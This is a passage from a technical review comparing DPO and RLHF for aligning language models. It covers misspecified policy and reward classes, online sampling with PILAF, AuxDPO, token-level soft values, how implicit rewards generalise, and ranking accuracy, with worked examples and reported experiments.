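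For a log-linear policy, setting $\nabla J$ to zero amounts to a least-squares regression of reward differences on feature differences, in which each pair's weight is the product of its two probabilities under the trained policy. At the uniform reference policy, all three pairs in the example have equal weight, and the regression gives $u = -0.5$. That value favours response 2, so the policy generates response 2 more often, which changes the weights. $u$ eventually settles at −1.0, where the comparison of responses 2 and 3 has 66% of the weight. The comparison of responses 1 and 3, which pulled DPO in the wrong direction, has only 9% and so has little effect on RLHF, because the policy mostly generates response 2 and the product of the other two probabilities is small.

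### When DPO is a forward projection

Some researchers say that RLHF computes a reverse projection of the target policy and DPO a forward one. Ji, Lu and colleagues take this view of language models in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) and propose a method based on the reverse divergence. Li, Xu and colleagues make the same argument about image generators in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025). They conclude that DPO spreads probability over everything the target makes likely, which dilutes the results, while minimizing the reverse divergence concentrates probability on what people like most.

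The running example shows that DPO does not in general converge to the forward projection of the target policy. With equal pair frequencies, DPO converges to −0.43, while the projection is at −0.68. With the tenfold imbalance, the two values have opposite signs.

The theorem of Li and colleagues is about a different setting, in which each prompt comes with many responses instead of two and the reference policy generates all of them. Suppose there are $K$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$. The generalised loss compares two distributions over which response is best, one proportional to $e^{r(y_i)}$ and the other to $e^{\hat r_\theta(y_i)}$. With $K = 2$, this is the ordinary DPO loss. As $K$ grows, the average over samples from the reference policy approaches an average over all responses, and the gradient of the loss approaches that of

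$$\text{KL}(\hat p^*\,\|\,\hat p_\theta), \qquad \hat p^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}, \qquad \hat p_\theta\propto\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\beta}.$$

This is a forward divergence, but $\hat p^*$ and $\hat p_\theta$ equal the target policy and the trained policy only when $\beta = 1$. For smaller $\beta$, both are much closer to the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 1 changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of 22,000 under the target policy, but by only 2.7 under $\hat p^*$. A tendency to cover all of $\hat p^*$ is therefore weak evidence of how widely the trained model spreads its actual responses.

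A small change to the running example satisfies the conditions. If people chose the best of all three responses at once, and their choices followed the same exponential rule, they would pick each response with exactly its target probability at $\beta = 1$. Fitting the policy to those choices would give the forward projection, $\theta = -0.68$. Comparisons of two responses at a time are enough to recover the same rewards, but fitting a restricted policy to them gives a different result.

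Reversing the divergence on pairs does not turn DPO into RLHF either. Li and colleagues prove that their reverse loss has the same gradient direction as reinforcement learning at $\beta = 1$, again with many samples from the reference policy, but in practice they train on pairs. With exact preference probabilities and equal frequencies, the pairwise version moves the running example only from −0.43 to −0.50, about an eighth of the way to RLHF's answer. Their method did score higher than DPO on all three base image models they tested, as measured by PickScore, a model trained to predict which image people prefer. These gains do not establish that the method computes a reverse projection of the target policy.

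### Which of the two models is too small

RLHF trains a reward model and a policy, either of which can be too small, while DPO trains only a policy. Shi and colleagues compare the values of $J$ that the two methods reach, assuming unlimited data, exact optimisation and preference pairs sampled from the reference policy. How they compare depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy model can represent the optimal policy.

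| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the target policy** | Both methods reach the target | DPO reaches the target; RLHF may not |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | RLHF reaches the in-class optimum; DPO may not | Either can be better; they are equal if both models have the same restrictions |

The running example has an adequate reward model and an inadequate policy. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can be strictly worse than two-stage reinforcement learning in this case. Their counterexample uses the same policy class as the running example, up to a rescaling of its parameter. Responses 1 and 2 both have reward $r$, response 3 has reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. Changing $\theta$ favours one of responses 1 and 2 at the expense of the other, and people prefer both to response 3 equally strongly,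 so the comparisons with response 3 cancel. The tie between responses 1 and 2 also favours $\theta = 0$. DPO therefore returns the reference policy for every $r$ and $\beta$.

RLHF can do better by sacrificing one of the good responses. Moving most of the probability to response 1 leaves very little for response 2, but it also removes much of the probability of response 3. For this class, the move is worthwhile despite the KL penalty once $r$ exceeds $3\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of response 3 also approaches zero under RLHF, while under DPO it stays at one third.

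Gopalan and colleagues call this reward function degenerate because of its symmetry. The criticism is fair, since an exact cancellation is unlikely in real data. But their own example, which has three different rewards, shows that the gap between the methods doesn't depend on the symmetry.

The opposite case arises when the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. The three rewards stay the same and the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must give response 3 the average of the other two rewards. The best fit is then a constant reward. RLHF's second stage has nothing to optimise except the KL penalty, so it returns the reference policy, while DPO finds the target. This case has some practical relevance because developers have often used reward models much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following, which used a 6-billion-parameter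 reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

When the reward model and the policy are both too small, the simplest case is when the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express implicitly. RLHF and DPO then fit the same preference data with the same set of rewards, so they find the same reward, $\hat r$. RLHF then optimises the policy against $\hat r$. Because $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of the DPO policy, that policy is by construction the best of all policies for $\hat r$. It is also in the policy class, so RLHF returns it.

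If RLHF in the running example used a reward model limited to multiples of (1, −1, 0), it would make the same mistakes as DPO. With the tenfold imbalance, the reward model would score response 1 above response 2, and reinforcement learning would then raise the probability of response 1. The advantage of two stages comes entirely from having a less restricted reward model. Generating new responses in the second stage cannot recover information lost in the first.

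When the reward model and the policy class are restricted differently and neither is adequate, Shi and colleagues construct examples in which each method does better, even when one set of rewards contains the other. In one, RLHF can choose an extra reward function that fits the labels better but doubles the true gap between the good responses and the bad one. RLHF then moves the policy about twice as far as it should, while DPO, whose policy class excludes that reward, stays close to the in-class optimum. RLHF does better in another example because its only available reward function, though wrong, happens to move the policy away from the reference, where DPO would have left it. These examples prove that both outcomes are possible but don't establish which is more common.

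### Sampling pairs from the current policy

DPO differs from RLHF partly because its pairs come from a fixed dataset. Online DPO removes that difference by generating new pairs from the policy during training and collecting labels for them. PILAF, a sampling scheme that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, also chooses the pairs so that the DPO gradient resembles the RLHF gradient.

The idea comes from a Taylor expansion. If the implicit rewards are close to the true ones, then

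$$\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta)\approx\sigma'(\Delta\hat r_\theta)\,(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r_\theta).$$

The DPO gradient therefore contains the same error as the RLHF gradient, multiplied by $\sigma'(\Delta\hat r_\theta)$, the slope of the logistic function. PILAF cancels the slope by sampling each pair with probability proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')}{\sigma'(\Delta\hat r_\theta)}.$$

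It does this by mixing two kinds of pairs. In one, both responses come from the current policy. In the other, one response comes from a version of the policy moved further from the reference and the other from a version moved back toward it.

The approximation requires the implicit rewards to fit well, which a restricted policy may be unable to achieve. Shi and colleagues' bound on the remaining error also grows roughly exponentially with the range of rewards. They show that the approximation can fail completely, using the symmetric example with $r = 12$, $\beta = 1$ and $\theta$ limited to values between −2 and 2. $J$ is 8.00 at the reference policy and 9.93 at either end of the range. Online DPO with PILAF nevertheless settles at the reference policy, which has the lowest $J$ in the class.

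By symmetry, the gradient of $J$ is also zero at the reference policy. But $J$ has a minimum there, so RLHF moves away from the reference after any small disturbance. Under PILAF, the policy returns to the reference after the same disturbance. The labels barely distinguish a reward difference of 12 from one of 6, and the sampler cannot recover the missing information.

Online sampling does help in other cases. Shi and colleagues change the rewards to 24, 12 and 0, and restrict the reward model in the same way as the policy, so RLHF and ordinary DPO both give $\theta \approx 0.76$, with a $J$ of about 15.6. Online DPO that samples directly from the current policy reaches the boundary at $\theta = 2$, where $J$ is about 20.3. As the policy shifts toward response 1, it generates more of the pairs that push it further in that direction. Online DPO can therefore do better than RLHF with a reward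 model trained on the original data, but better sampling does not guarantee reaching the in-class optimum in general.

### Experiments with GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward, which let them compute exact preference probabilities and evaluate the results with the same reward.

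The restricted policy was a network with the first half of its blocks frozen and the rest trained. The restricted reward model had only its last block and output layer trained on preference data. The unrestricted reward model was the true reward itself. Each experiment used three random seeds.

RLHF did better than DPO with the true reward and a half-frozen policy, while DPO did better with the restricted reward model and a fully trained policy. DPO also did better when both the reward model and the policy were restricted, which the paper attributes to the reward model being the weaker of the two. All three results are in the direction the theory predicts.

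The experiment is less direct than the theory. The DPO runs were online but sampled from the current policy without PILAF, on the grounds that the two samplers are very close at $\beta = 0.1$. For stability, the RLHF runs replaced the usual reinforcement learning algorithm with a regression of implicit reward differences on true ones, using pairs from the current policy. The regression's gradient matches that of $J$ above. The experiment therefore mainly compares two ways of measuring error on similar samples, one in rewards and the other in preference probabilities.

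Freezing half the blocks also makes a model harder to train, and nobody checked that the target policy was representable before the freeze and unrepresentable after it. When Shi and colleagues increased the scale of the rewards, RLHF outperformed online DPO even with a fully trained policy, as their analysis of the Taylor expansion predicts. A gap between the methods is therefore consistent with a small policy class but doesn't show that the small class caused it.

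The same distinction may explain why earlier comparisons of DPO and RLHF disagreed. Shi and colleagues note that RLHF performed better in a 2024 study that gave it a perfect reward signal, while DPO performed better in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was a version of GPT-2-large with little training. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and the studies also differed in their models, data and tuning.

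### Error bounds with a restricted reward model

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared the methods through bounds on their error with $n$ comparisons. They assume a reward model that is linear in $d_R$ features and a log-linear policy with $d_P$ features. The error is the shortfall in expected reward, without a KL penalty, relative to the best possible policy $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. If the best linear approximation to the true reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the bounds are, leaving out constants and logarithms,

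$$\text{RLHF:}\quad \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{d_R/n}+\varepsilon,$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}+\min\big\{\varepsilon,\ \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)\big\}.$$

Here $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy for the KL-penalised objective. The first term appears in both bounds because both methods optimise a penalised objective, while the error excludes the penalty. The second term is the error from limited data. At fixed $\beta$, it falls faster with $n$ for DPO, but a small $\beta$ increases it more for DPO than for RLHF. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ makes DPO's second term of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, comparable to RLHF's.

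The last term concerns representation. More data cannot remove $\varepsilon$ from the RLHF bound, but Nika and colleagues argue that lowering $\beta$ as the data grow makes the last term of the DPO bound vanish. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' case of a restricted reward model and an adequate policy.

It does not extend to a policy class that is too small. Nika and colleagues assume that the target policy is log-linear, which makes $\pi_{\theta^*}$ equal to $\pi^*$ and the divergence between them zero. Without that assumption, their argument needs the divergence to stay bounded as $\beta$ falls. The identity for $J$ gives

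$$\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)=\beta\log Z-J(\pi_{\theta^*}).$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\beta\log Z$ approaches the highest reward of any response, and $J(\pi_{\theta^*})$ approaches the highest expected reward the class can reach. If the class falls short of the best response, the product of $\beta$ and the divergence stays positive, and the divergence grows without limit. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help with this part of the error. In the symmetric example with rewards of 12, the best expected reward within the allowed range is 10.59, so the product approaches 1.41.

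### The local geometry of RLHF and AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues looked for a way to get the RLHF answer from the DPO loss. They start with the case of large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference and a quadratic function approximates $J$ well. Maximising that function gives

$$\theta\approx\theta_0+\frac1\beta\,F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}^{\top}\big].$$

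The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, and $F^\dagger$ is its pseudo-inverse. The Fisher information measures how much the policy's output distribution changes when the parameters move slightly in a given direction. The expectation is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Multiplying it by $F^\dagger$ gives a natural gradient step, which accounts for how much each parameter change alters the policy.

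In the running example, the gradients of the three log-probabilities at the reference policy are 1, −1 and 0. The expectation is $(2-3)/3 = -1/3$ and $F = 2/3$, so the step is $-0.5/\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, the step is −0.050, close to the exact in-class optimum of about −0.053. At $\beta = 1$, it is −0.5, half the exact value of −1.0.

The reward of response 3 has dropped out of the calculation. More generally, the step depends on the reward only through $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}]$. Two reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy, in this approximation, whenever their difference $\delta$ satisfies

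$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\big]=0.$$

The functions that satisfy this condition form a null space and divide all rewards into equivalence classes. In the example, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same gap between responses 1 and 2, so (2, 3, 1) is equivalent to (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, near the reference policy, each equivalence class contains exactly one expressible reward, and that this reward has the smallest norm in its class when the norm is weighted by the reference policy.

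DPO goes wrong here because it fits the policy to comparisons between response 3 and the other two, which the policy class cannot represent. This distorts the gap between responses 1 and 2. RLHF doesn't need the policy class to represent those comparisons.

AuxDPO gives the loss another way to fit them. It adds an auxiliary number $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each response, so that the predicted reward difference for a pair becomes

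$$\hat r_\theta(y_w)+\delta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)-\delta(y_l).$$

It then minimises the DPO loss over $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, while keeping $\delta$ in the null space. The implicit reward and $\delta$ can together express any reward function, at least in the linear approximation, so they can fit every preference exactly and the pair frequencies no longer affect the result. Since $\delta$ can only absorb reward differences that don't affect the RLHF solution, $\theta$ converges to that solution. After training, developers discard $\delta$ and keep the policy.

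In the example, $\delta$ must be the same for responses 1 and 2 but can differ for response 3. The gap of −1 between the first two then requires $u = -0.5$, and the other comparisons fit if $\delta$ is 1.5 higher for responses 1 and 2 than for response 3. Gopalan and colleagues obtained $\theta = -0.50$ in both simulations, one with equal frequencies and one with the tenfold imbalance. The expected reward is 2.20 on the scale used here.

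AuxDPO removes the harmful dependence on the data, but doesn't reach the in-class optimum at $\beta = 1$. Its $J$ is 2.12, compared with 2.15 for RLHF and 2.11 for DPO with equal frequencies. The guarantee that it finds the RLHF policy holds only for large $\beta$. With a small $\beta$, the policy can move so far from the reference policy that the null space computed there no longer describes which reward differences matter.

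### Whether misspecification explains AuxDPO's gains

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models. In one experiment, they trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each. In a second, they trained on 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions, pairing correct with incorrect answers, and tested on the rest. They also tested two other DPO variants: IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which penalises a fall in the probability of the preferred response.

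| Method | Accuracy after UltraFeedback training | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro training |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO gained 13.9 percentage points from UltraFeedback, while DPO gained 1.7. This improvement is large in practice, but its link to misspecification is much weaker than in the three-response example.

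In the simulation with the tenfold imbalance, IPO and DPOP both moved the policy in the wrong direction, to $\theta = 0.10$, but they beat DPO by about 5 points on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training. Something other than a correction for a small policy class can evidently improve this score, and AuxDPO may benefit from it too. MMLU-Pro also measures exam accuracy, while the theory concerns KL-penalised reward. UltraFeedback labels reflect general judgments of quality, so a policy could have a higher KL-penalised reward under those preferences without answering more exam questions correctly.

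The auxiliary variables may also work differently at this scale than in the theory, where possible responses far outnumber parameters and leave a large null space. A real dataset has far fewer responses than the model has parameters. Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint separately on each batch, with four pairs per device. Those eight responses give eight gradient vectors in a space of 8 billion dimensions, which will almost always be linearly independent. Then only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO.

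The implementation avoids this by replacing the constraint with a soft penalty and adding a term that rewards larger values of $\delta$. This keeps the auxiliary variables active, but their values generally lie outside the null space. They may still account for some reward differences that the policy cannot express. They could also act as adjustable margins that change how strongly each pair influences the model, which might help even if the policy class were large enough to represent the target policy.

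Varying the number of trainable parameters gives more relevant evidence. If a small policy class causes DPO's problems, AuxDPO's advantage should be largest when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues trained between 25% and 100% of each model's blocks, and also tried training only the last block or a small adapter inside it. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings, which fits the explanation. But they do not report a steady decline in its advantage as more of the model is trained, and the large gain on MMLU-Pro came from training the whole model, where a shortage of capacity should matter least.

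None of these experiments includes RLHF. The theory predicts that AuxDPO moves the policy toward the one RLHF would find in the same class, but a benchmark score cannot confirm this. A direct test would train policies with both methods on preferences generated from a known reward, with the same parameters frozen. It would measure whether AuxDPO closes the gap in $J$ and whether the gap disappears once the policy can represent the target.

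## Whether language models can represent their target

Nobody can check directly whether a real language model can represent its target policy, because the target is a distribution over more responses than anyone could list. The indirect evidence comes from the target's token-level form and from experiments on how accurately trained models fit preference pairs and generalise from them. The token-level form makes it plausible that a model cannot represent its target, but most of the experiments measure something other than the model's capacity to do so.

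### The target policy one token at a time

A language model gives a probability to each next token, so it represents the target only if it gets the right probability at every step. Write $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$ and $y_{\le t}$ for the tokens up to and including it. The target weights each whole response by $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Adding up the weights of all responses that begin with $y_{\le t}$, and dividing by the total for those that begin with $y_{<t}$, gives

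$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{<t}\big]}.$$

Both expectations average over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. The denominator is the same for every choice of $y_t$, so

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{q^*(x,y_{\le t})/\beta},\qquad q^*(x,y_{\le t}) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big].$$

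The quantity $q^*$ is a soft value. It lies between the average and the highest reward among the possible continuations, close to the average when $\beta$ is large and close to the highest when $\beta$ is small. At the last token no continuations remain, so $q^*$ equals the reward.

A two-token example shows what this requires of the policy. The first token is A or B, and the second is C or D. The reward is 2 if the second token is C and 0 if it is D. The reference policy picks A or B with equal probability, but it follows A with C 90% of the time and B with C 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the soft value of A is $\log(0.9e^2+0.1)\approx 1.91$ and that of B is $\log(0.1e^2+0.9)\approx 0.49$. The target therefore raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.80, even though the reward does not depend on the first token.

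| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Target policy | Implicit reward from first token | From second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 2 | 0.450 | 0.793 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.48 | −1.91 | −1.43 |
| B, C | 2 | 0.050 | 0.088 | −0.94 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| B, D | 0 | 0.450 | 0.107 | −0.94 | −0.49 | −1.43 |

The totals are as simple as the reward, but their parts are not. A reward model has to detect one fact about the finished response, whereas the policy has to encode how the reference policy tends to continue from each possible opening. For the first line of a mathematical solution, this includes how often the reference policy would go on to reach the right answer.

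Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, and they suggest this is why developers get acceptable results from small reward models but not from small policies. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much more likely misspecification is. The trained model starts as the reference policy, so its internal states may already carry much information about how the reference policy would continue. RLHF also has to train a policy toward the same target in its second stage. Its advantage is that the first stage can learn the reward without learning $q^*$.

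### What a complicated value function costs in data

DPO can also need more data than reward learning when the policy class does contain the target. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens, where $d$ numerical features describe each choice and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. The policy's first-token weights must also account for the value of the second token, which can bring in all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the mean squared errors in the learned reward differences are of order

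$$\text{reward model:}\quad \frac{k\log d}{n},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO:}\quad \frac{d}{n}.$$

No method of fitting the DPO policy can achieve an error of lower order than $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. Both errors shrink to zero as the amount of data grows, because both models can represent their targets. The result is therefore about estimation and would hold even without a representation gap.

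The practical size of this advantage is less clear. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that effective reward models on frozen features use between 4.2% and 7.5% of those features. With 4,096 features and 5% in use, $k\log d$ is about 1,700, so DPO would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. The $k\log d/n$ rate also requires an estimator that directly limits the number of nonzero weights, which is computationally hard. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. This bound is no smaller than $d/n$ when $n$ exceeds $d^2$, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator in the range where the lower limit on DPO's error applies.

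An experiment on GPT-2-large is consistent with the theory. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, labeled either for overall quality or for safety. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs, but as the number of pairs fell, the reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards. Shi and colleagues did not test whether sparsity was the reason.

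### The gap between generating and verifying

Two-stage methods, which train a reward model and then train a policy on its scores, usually beat DPO. This is puzzling because the reward model is trained only on the preference pairs, so its scores cannot add information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates the reason in a larger set of experiments, using Pythia language models that summarise Reddit posts.

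The experiment kept the two methods as similar as possible. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human preference pairs, and both arms trained the policy with the DPO loss. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO then trained the policy on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline policy's, and this gap stayed roughly constant across different amounts of preference data.

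Swamy and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO to a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, so reward learning quickly finds a simple reward that fits the labels. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The token-level formula is consistent with this explanation, since a language model's next-token scores have to encode soft values and not just rewards.

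Two findings support the premise that judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no discernible improvement. Swamy and colleagues also tried to eliminate the gap. Online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most when the summaries were only two words long, and not at all when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A model that knew the human summary well enough to compute ROUGE-L could copy it, so judging is no easier than writing in this case.

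These tests are a serious attempt to refute the hypothesis, but each changes more than one thing. In the two-word summary test, GPT-4o supplied the preferences, and such short summaries leave little room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L test, further ordinary DPO training still raised the score slightly, so a ceiling can't fully explain the result. The reward model may have failed to learn an awkward metric.

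Shi and colleagues treat the generation-verification gap as a case where the policy class does not contain the target. Swamy and colleagues describe it instead as a shortage of data. They predict that the advantage of online training would vanish with unlimited preference pairs, whereas a policy class that is too small would leave a gap however much data there was. The roughly constant gap in their experiment fits either explanation, because they could not approach the unlimited-data case.

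### How implicit rewards generalise

A direct test contradicts part of the generation-verification account. If DPO's implicit reward were less accurate because the policy had to learn to generate good responses, then a policy that cannot generate them should have an inaccurate implicit reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general.

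Pythia-1B was trained with the DPO loss to prefer correct cycles to incorrect ones. On new graphs, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, which adds a separate output for the reward. The same policy generated no correct cycles.

A theorem explains how this is possible. An implicit reward can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so a correct answer that began with probability $10^{-20}$ would end with at most about $2 \times 10^{-16}$. The target policy for a reward of $\delta$ for correct answers and 0 for the rest is one example. When the reference policy almost never succeeds, the soft values of nearly all openings are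 close to zero, and the target involves very little planning. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies, but the gap doesn't explain why implicit rewards are often less accurate.

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, by a vector belonging to that token. If the hidden states are frozen and every response is one token long, a DPO update changes only the vectors of the two tokens it compares. The difference in implicit reward between two tokens that never occur in training therefore stays the same, and the model ranks them no better than chance however long it trains. An explicit reward model applies one shared vector to the hidden state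 of the whole response, so what it learns can carry over to new words with similar hidden states.

For longer responses, the effect can be worse than no transfer, because raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another that would have fitted in the same place. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked all the original responses correctly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked 100% correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, so they almost always preferred the response that disagreed.

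Results on ordinary preference data were less extreme. The table gives average accuracy over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback contains general conversations and RewardMATH contains mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
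| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse on new wordings of familiar material, but they did 10 points better when models trained on conversations had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Both the reversal and the perfect training accuracy in the agreement experiment are hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of capacity. The models could represent the preferences they had seen, but they differed in what they inferred about the rest.

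Changing the loss can also improve an implicit reward without enlarging the network. The DPO loss constrains the sum of a response's token-level log-ratios, so with limited data, many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit equally well. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the log-ratio of each partial solution, divided by its length, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in step-by-step mathematical solutions, this raised the F1 score of the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.8 with DPO to 39.1. At least some of DPO's weakness on partial responses therefore comes from what its loss leaves undetermined.

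### Fitting the training pairs

The most direct argument for a small representation gap is that modern networks have far more parameters than preference datasets have pairs. Yang and colleagues assume that the best policy in the class comes close to the required log-odds on every training pair, and they say they expect this of overparameterised networks. That is sensible, because each pair imposes one condition, and a model with billions of parameters can usually satisfy tens of thousands of conditions at once.

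But the assumption covers only the pairs in the dataset. The target policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and a model can match it on all the training pairs while differing from it on almost all other responses. Gopalan and colleagues' projection theorem describes the limit of infinite data, where the conditions may cover every response and outnumber the parameters. With a fixed dataset and a large model, the loss has many near-perfect solutions, and the architecture and training path determine which one training reaches. The model's limitations then mainly affect how it handles responses outside the dataset.

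This makes it hard to infer a representation gap from a trained model. Neither high accuracy on the training pairs nor poor accuracy on new pairs shows whether the model can represent the target. The frozen-block experiments from the previous section at least vary capacity deliberately.

### Low ranking accuracy

Some evidence that preference training falls short comes from ranking accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most openly available preference-trained models scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B each scored 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation data.

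Unlike Wills and colleagues' contextual preference accuracy, ranking accuracy does not adjust for where the reference policy started. It also depends heavily on response length. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so 20 extra tokens with an average factor of one half make a response about a million times less probable. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers ranking accuracy. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the two models' scores rose to 54% and 53%.

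They then compared these scores with what perfect training would achieve. If a fraction $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the target policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Zephyr's target policy had a median ranking accuracy of 99% over a range of $\beta$. Across four models, with and without the length adjustment, the trained policies' ranking accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below their targets' median.

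The ideal figures are less reliable than the measured ones, because the exponent $1/\beta$ magnifies any error in $\alpha$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 90% preference multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion. Chen and colleagues replace unanimous votes with a probability just below 1, so the target can look almost certain to rank a pair correctly when the true preference is much weaker.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tracked how the models ranked the responses in individual training pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. Substantial improvement came only with much more training, when the model was already overfitting.

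A loss threshold explains the slow progress. If the reference policy makes the worse response in a pair $e^c$ times as probable as the better one, DPO corrects the ranking only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss starts at 0.69 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, must fall to 0.31 when $c = 10$ and to 0.007 when $c = 50$. The model later corrected many more training pairs, so its policy class evidently contains policies that rank them correctly. Stopping before that point kept the ranking accuracy low, but it was probably the right choice given the overfitting.

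### When the target policy itself ranks a pair wrongly

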